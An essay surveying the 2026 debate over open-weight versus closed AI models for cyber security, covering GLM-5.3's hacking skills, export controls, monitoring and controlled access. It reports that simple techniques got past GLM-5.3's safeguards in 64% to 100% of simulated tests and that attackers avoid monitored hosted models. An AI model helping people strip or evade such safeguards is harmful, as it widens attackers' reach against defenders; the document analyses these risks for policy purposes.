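By 2026, open models were capable enough that the dispute over releasing weights was about actual models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open models had the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a lag that had been six to ten months in 2025. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to repair software using the best closed models before attackers get equally good open ones.

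Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made the issue urgent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners and later published the weights.

Anthropic's researchers objected to how Z.ai had done this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but concede that defenders can benefit too.

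Outsiders can't retrain Claude, so the techniques common to both tests presumably didn't involve changing any weights. The 64% to 100% results therefore show that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, but not that every open model's safeguards must be. Z.ai could have made GLM-5.3's stronger. The objection to openness itself is that skilled attackers could then have removed those stronger safeguards.

Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, takes the other side in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He had argued in early autumn that even an open release of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, would have left the world "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of a great change. A flood of critical software flaws, called "Black October", followed. By the end of the month, he still largely held his view but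 was nervous about it, and he admitted that "fine" understated the disruption and expense ahead.

His main argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. A large number of disclosures also doesn't prove that attackers are winning, because defenders disclose flaws in order to fix them. The October figures alone can't show whether open or closed models found the flaws.

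Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders are likely to have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe, a security researcher, wants closed companies to offer their best cyber models widely, with monitoring, and American companies to publish more open models. The argument about defenders is plausible for large software firms, but less reassuring for a hospital with old equipment and no security team, which may get software fixes long after attackers get the model.

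The dispute also concerns economic growth and the concentration of power. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, while Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, prefers a more cautious approach. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent an extreme concentration of power. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that open development is secure and good for economic growth.

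An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should ban open models that fail safety assessments. Copies would survive, but most people get models through large download sites or rent computers from large cloud companies, and American law can reach both. The ban would push dangerous models underground and make them less attractive to ordinary users. It would do less to stop determined attackers, who are the main worry. The article also acknowledges that reaching companies and customers outside American jurisdiction would require international cooperation.

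*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies to this dispute. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report recommends no particular policy. Tse and colleagues cite it for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but their own framework calls for stricter capability limits before an open release than before a closed one. Z.ai, a leading publisher of open models, helped write that framework and so accepts the stricter standard for open releases.

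### Secret weights and controlled access

Much of the case for closed models is a case for controlled access. Secret weights make attacks harder to compute, while controlled access lets the owner know who is using a model, watch for abuse, close accounts and replace the model when something goes wrong. The owner needs to keep the weights secret to have full control, but secrecy alone isn't enough. For example, a secret model on a customer's phone may answer unlimited queries that its owner never sees.

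Monitoring can deter attackers even if it fails to stop every request. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers avoided the best hosted models because using them would expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, since hackers could run it themselves. The protection had come from providers being able to see what users were doing, not from keeping the weights secret.

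This also explains why Saxe can call GLM-5.2 an emergency and still oppose tight restrictions on closed models. Once a good open model is out, restricting a closed one mainly takes tools away from defenders, because attackers already prefer the model where nobody can watch them. If open models catch up in four to seven months, controlled access to a closed model is useful for only about that long. Anthropic used its head start to give Mythos to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

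Control over a hosted model can also harm honest customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 not to provide two models to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a published model in this way. The ability to do so is the great advantage of hosting for someone worried about misuse, but it also gives a business that depended on those models a good reason to prefer open weights.

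An owner who keeps a model closed should therefore be able to name the controls that secrecy makes possible and show that they work. If a company hosts an undefended image classifier but never looks at the queries or updates the model, it gives up the benefits of outside testing for a fraction of a percentage point of protection. Secrecy may add just as little protection to a language model with dangerous skills, but a company that monitors the model's use and can withdraw it has a much better reason not to publish the weights.
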